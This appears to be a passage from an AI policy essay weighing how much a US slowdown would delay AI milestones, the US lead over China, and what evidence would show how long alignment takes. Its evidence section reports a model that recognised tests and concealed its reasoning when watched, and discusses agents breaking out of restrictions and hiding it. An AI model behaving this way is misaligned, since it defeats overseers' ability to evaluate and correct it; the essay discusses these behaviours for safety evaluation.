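Amodei's measures would probably delay AI by much less than the year or two he wants. The AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in AI from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, since the waits add up over successive models. Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if developers followed it throughout. The postponed training run causes a delay of only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues meanwhile, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these are middle estimates from a very uncertain model.

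Amodei's plan lets an agency extend the waiting period. Lifland would also limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. He has less faith in blocking individual models whose safety has not kept up, because risk assessment is still so poor that people could dispute each decision.

America's lead limits how long it can slow down alone. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models or copy methods that Americans have already shown to work. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so the article concludes that restricting American companies would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

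If Amodei is right about what a year can achieve, the United States might gain much of the benefit without a treaty. It cannot if Lifland is right that many years are needed, because even a 14-month lead would be far too short.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom would rather reach AGI quickly and pause before launching it. Christiano thinks that is dangerous while companies' security is so weak, because a finished system held back for safety might leak or be stolen, as he explains in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He wants to improve security first, so that a later pause is possible. There may be little time to do that. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to do all AI research by itself in 2027, whereas Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance is somewhat below 50%.

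### Observations that would favour one view

The most informative evidence will be whether methods that work on one model still work on the next. Amodei's estimate will look more plausible if the techniques behind Astra's improvement keep working as OpenAI trains stronger models, and Lifland's will look more plausible if each fix fails on the next model.

Ordinary safety tests are poor evidence of how long alignment will take. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. In a better test, one team would secretly train a bad goal into a model and an independent team would look for it. If the second team found such goals nearly every time, including in models trained to hide them, a short delay might be enough. Repeated failure on models no stronger than today's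 would suggest that alignment needs many years.

Embedded evaluators could also measure how often agents break out of their restrictions per million hours of work, and check whether the rate falls as models improve. Companies would have to report every incident, because otherwise a falling rate might only mean that models had become better at hiding breakouts.

OpenAI is building an automated researcher partly to work on alignment. If it produces methods that human researchers can understand and confirm on stronger models, many years of alignment work might take only one or two. If it mostly speeds up work on capabilities, where success is easier to measure, waiting for it will make alignment harder.

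Most of this evidence would take at least a year to collect, and a treaty with China would also take time. Amodei lists international coordination as the last of his three steps, though he says governments need not take them in order. If the United States slowed down alone for a year before starting serious talks, and the evidence then favoured Lifland's position, the United States would have used up most of its lead and would have less to offer China in a deal.
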